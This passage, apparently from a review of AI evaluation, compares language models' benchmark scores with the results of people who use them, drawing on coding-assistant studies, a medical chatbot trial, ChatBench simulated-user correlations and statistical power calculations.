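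No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks that people completed. People took 400 seconds per task without help and 78 seconds less with GPT-3.5, the only assistant that saved a significant amount of time. The effect also seems to have depended on the kind of task. With a model's help, people were 26% faster at rearranging data and 17% faster at editing existing code, but 11% slower at algorithmic problems. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so the models helped least with the kind of problem that developers had used to score them.

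Programmers' preferences were a worse guide to their performance than the benchmark was. They accepted only 5% of the code that CodeLlama-34b suggested as they typed, compared with 9% for the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but they worked faster with the larger model across autocomplete and chat combined. They also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, though they performed about equally well with both. These results directly support the objection to transcript judgments that people may do just as well with the version they like less.

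### Medical advice to the public

The largest gap between a model's score and people's results comes from a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, separately from the survey of 445 benchmarks. Members of the public used chatbots to work out what condition a patient might have and whether, for example, to stay at home or go to hospital. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

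| | Model alone | People using it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the condition | 95% | 34% |
| Choosing what to do | 56% | 44% |

On both tasks, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one. The models' scores were also misleading about which task people would do better. Tested alone, the models were far better at naming the condition than at choosing what to do, but people using them were better at choosing what to do.

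Raman and colleagues used data from the trial to trace where the accuracy in naming the condition was lost.

| Input to the model | Whose answer counts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description by a doctor | The model's | 95% |
| One message in a user's own words | The model's | 83% |
| Whole conversation with a user | The model's | 64% |
| Whole conversation with a user | The user's | 34% |

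Researchers could detect the first 31 points of this loss with a better benchmark, by collecting users' messages and scoring the model on them. The last 30 points are lost after the model has answered, so no test of the model alone can reveal them, however realistic its questions. If people named the right condition only when the model had done so, they adopted about half of its right answers (34 / 64 = 53%).

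The split between the first two losses depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes, and Raman and colleagues warn that the figures may not apply elsewhere. ChatBench suggests a different balance, since most of its failures with GPT-4o happened before the model gave a right answer, whereas about half of the loss in the medical trial came afterwards. Someone answering a multiple-choice question can match the chatbot's reply to one of four options, but a person with a list of possible illnesses has to decide which one to believe.

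Raman and colleagues describe another medical study, which also shows that favourable opinions are not enough to establish better task performance. Abaluck and colleagues (2026) gave health workers a language model to help them decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions, and the notes written with the model's help got better ratings, but the workers became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

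### Simulated users as a substitute

Developers often use a second language model to play the user, as in the voice-agent benchmarks with simulated callers. ChatBench allows a rare comparison between such simulated users and real people. The table shows how well several methods predicted people's accuracy on each question when they used each chatbot.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b |
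|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user from earlier work | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Chang and colleagues' simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The same simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated users mostly predicted people's accuracy less well than tests with no simulated user. For Llama, letting the model answer freely gave better predictions than either of these simulated users. The untrained version of the researchers' own simulator did not make the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training it on real conversations reduced this problem, and its average error per question was then 15 to 17 percentage points.

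Even the trained simulator leaves most of the variation unexplained, since a correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of it. The researchers tested it on new questions, but with the same two chatbots and people from the same study. It is still unclear whether the simulator can predict how people will do with a new model, which is what a developer needs to know. The same caution applies to the voice-agent results from simulated callers.

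### Why differences shrink when people take part

Large differences in a component's score tended to show up in people's results, but small ones often did not. People never did significantly better with the lower-scoring component in these comparisons. WER has been a less reliable guide to how well programs perform, since Wang, Acero and Chelba got better understanding from a transcript with a higher WER. But most of the experiments with people compared only two or three components, and few of those components differed in the kind of error they made, which is the difference that had made WER misleading.

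ChatBench suggests one reason why differences shrink. People improved the results of the weak model about as often as they worsened them, but they worsened those of the strong model far more often than they improved them. Both effects bring the two models closer together. As a rough check, suppose the choice of model matters only in the 34% of conversations that went as the benchmark assumes. The lead of 25 points would then shrink to

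0.34 × 25 = 8.5 points

The observed lead was 9 points when people used the chatbot from the start. The assumption is too simple, because the model also matters in other conversations. But it shows how quickly a lead can shrink when people ask their own questions and judge the answers themselves.

Search users made up for a weak component by entering more queries, and Skantze's operators did so by asking about landmarks. People can also get less from a strong component than it could give, but this effect may be smaller in speech recognition. A reader with a correct transcript usually has little left to do, whereas a patient using a good chatbot still has to describe the symptoms well.

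A smaller difference is also much harder to detect. If people succeed 70% of the time with the better of two components, an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point lead requires about 60 attempts with each component, while the same chance of detecting a 5-point lead requires about 1,380. Hersh and colleagues had 72 searches with each formula, on only six topics. Their experiment could have detected a very large benefit, but it had little chance of detecting the modest one that we might expect from a 17.6% better score.
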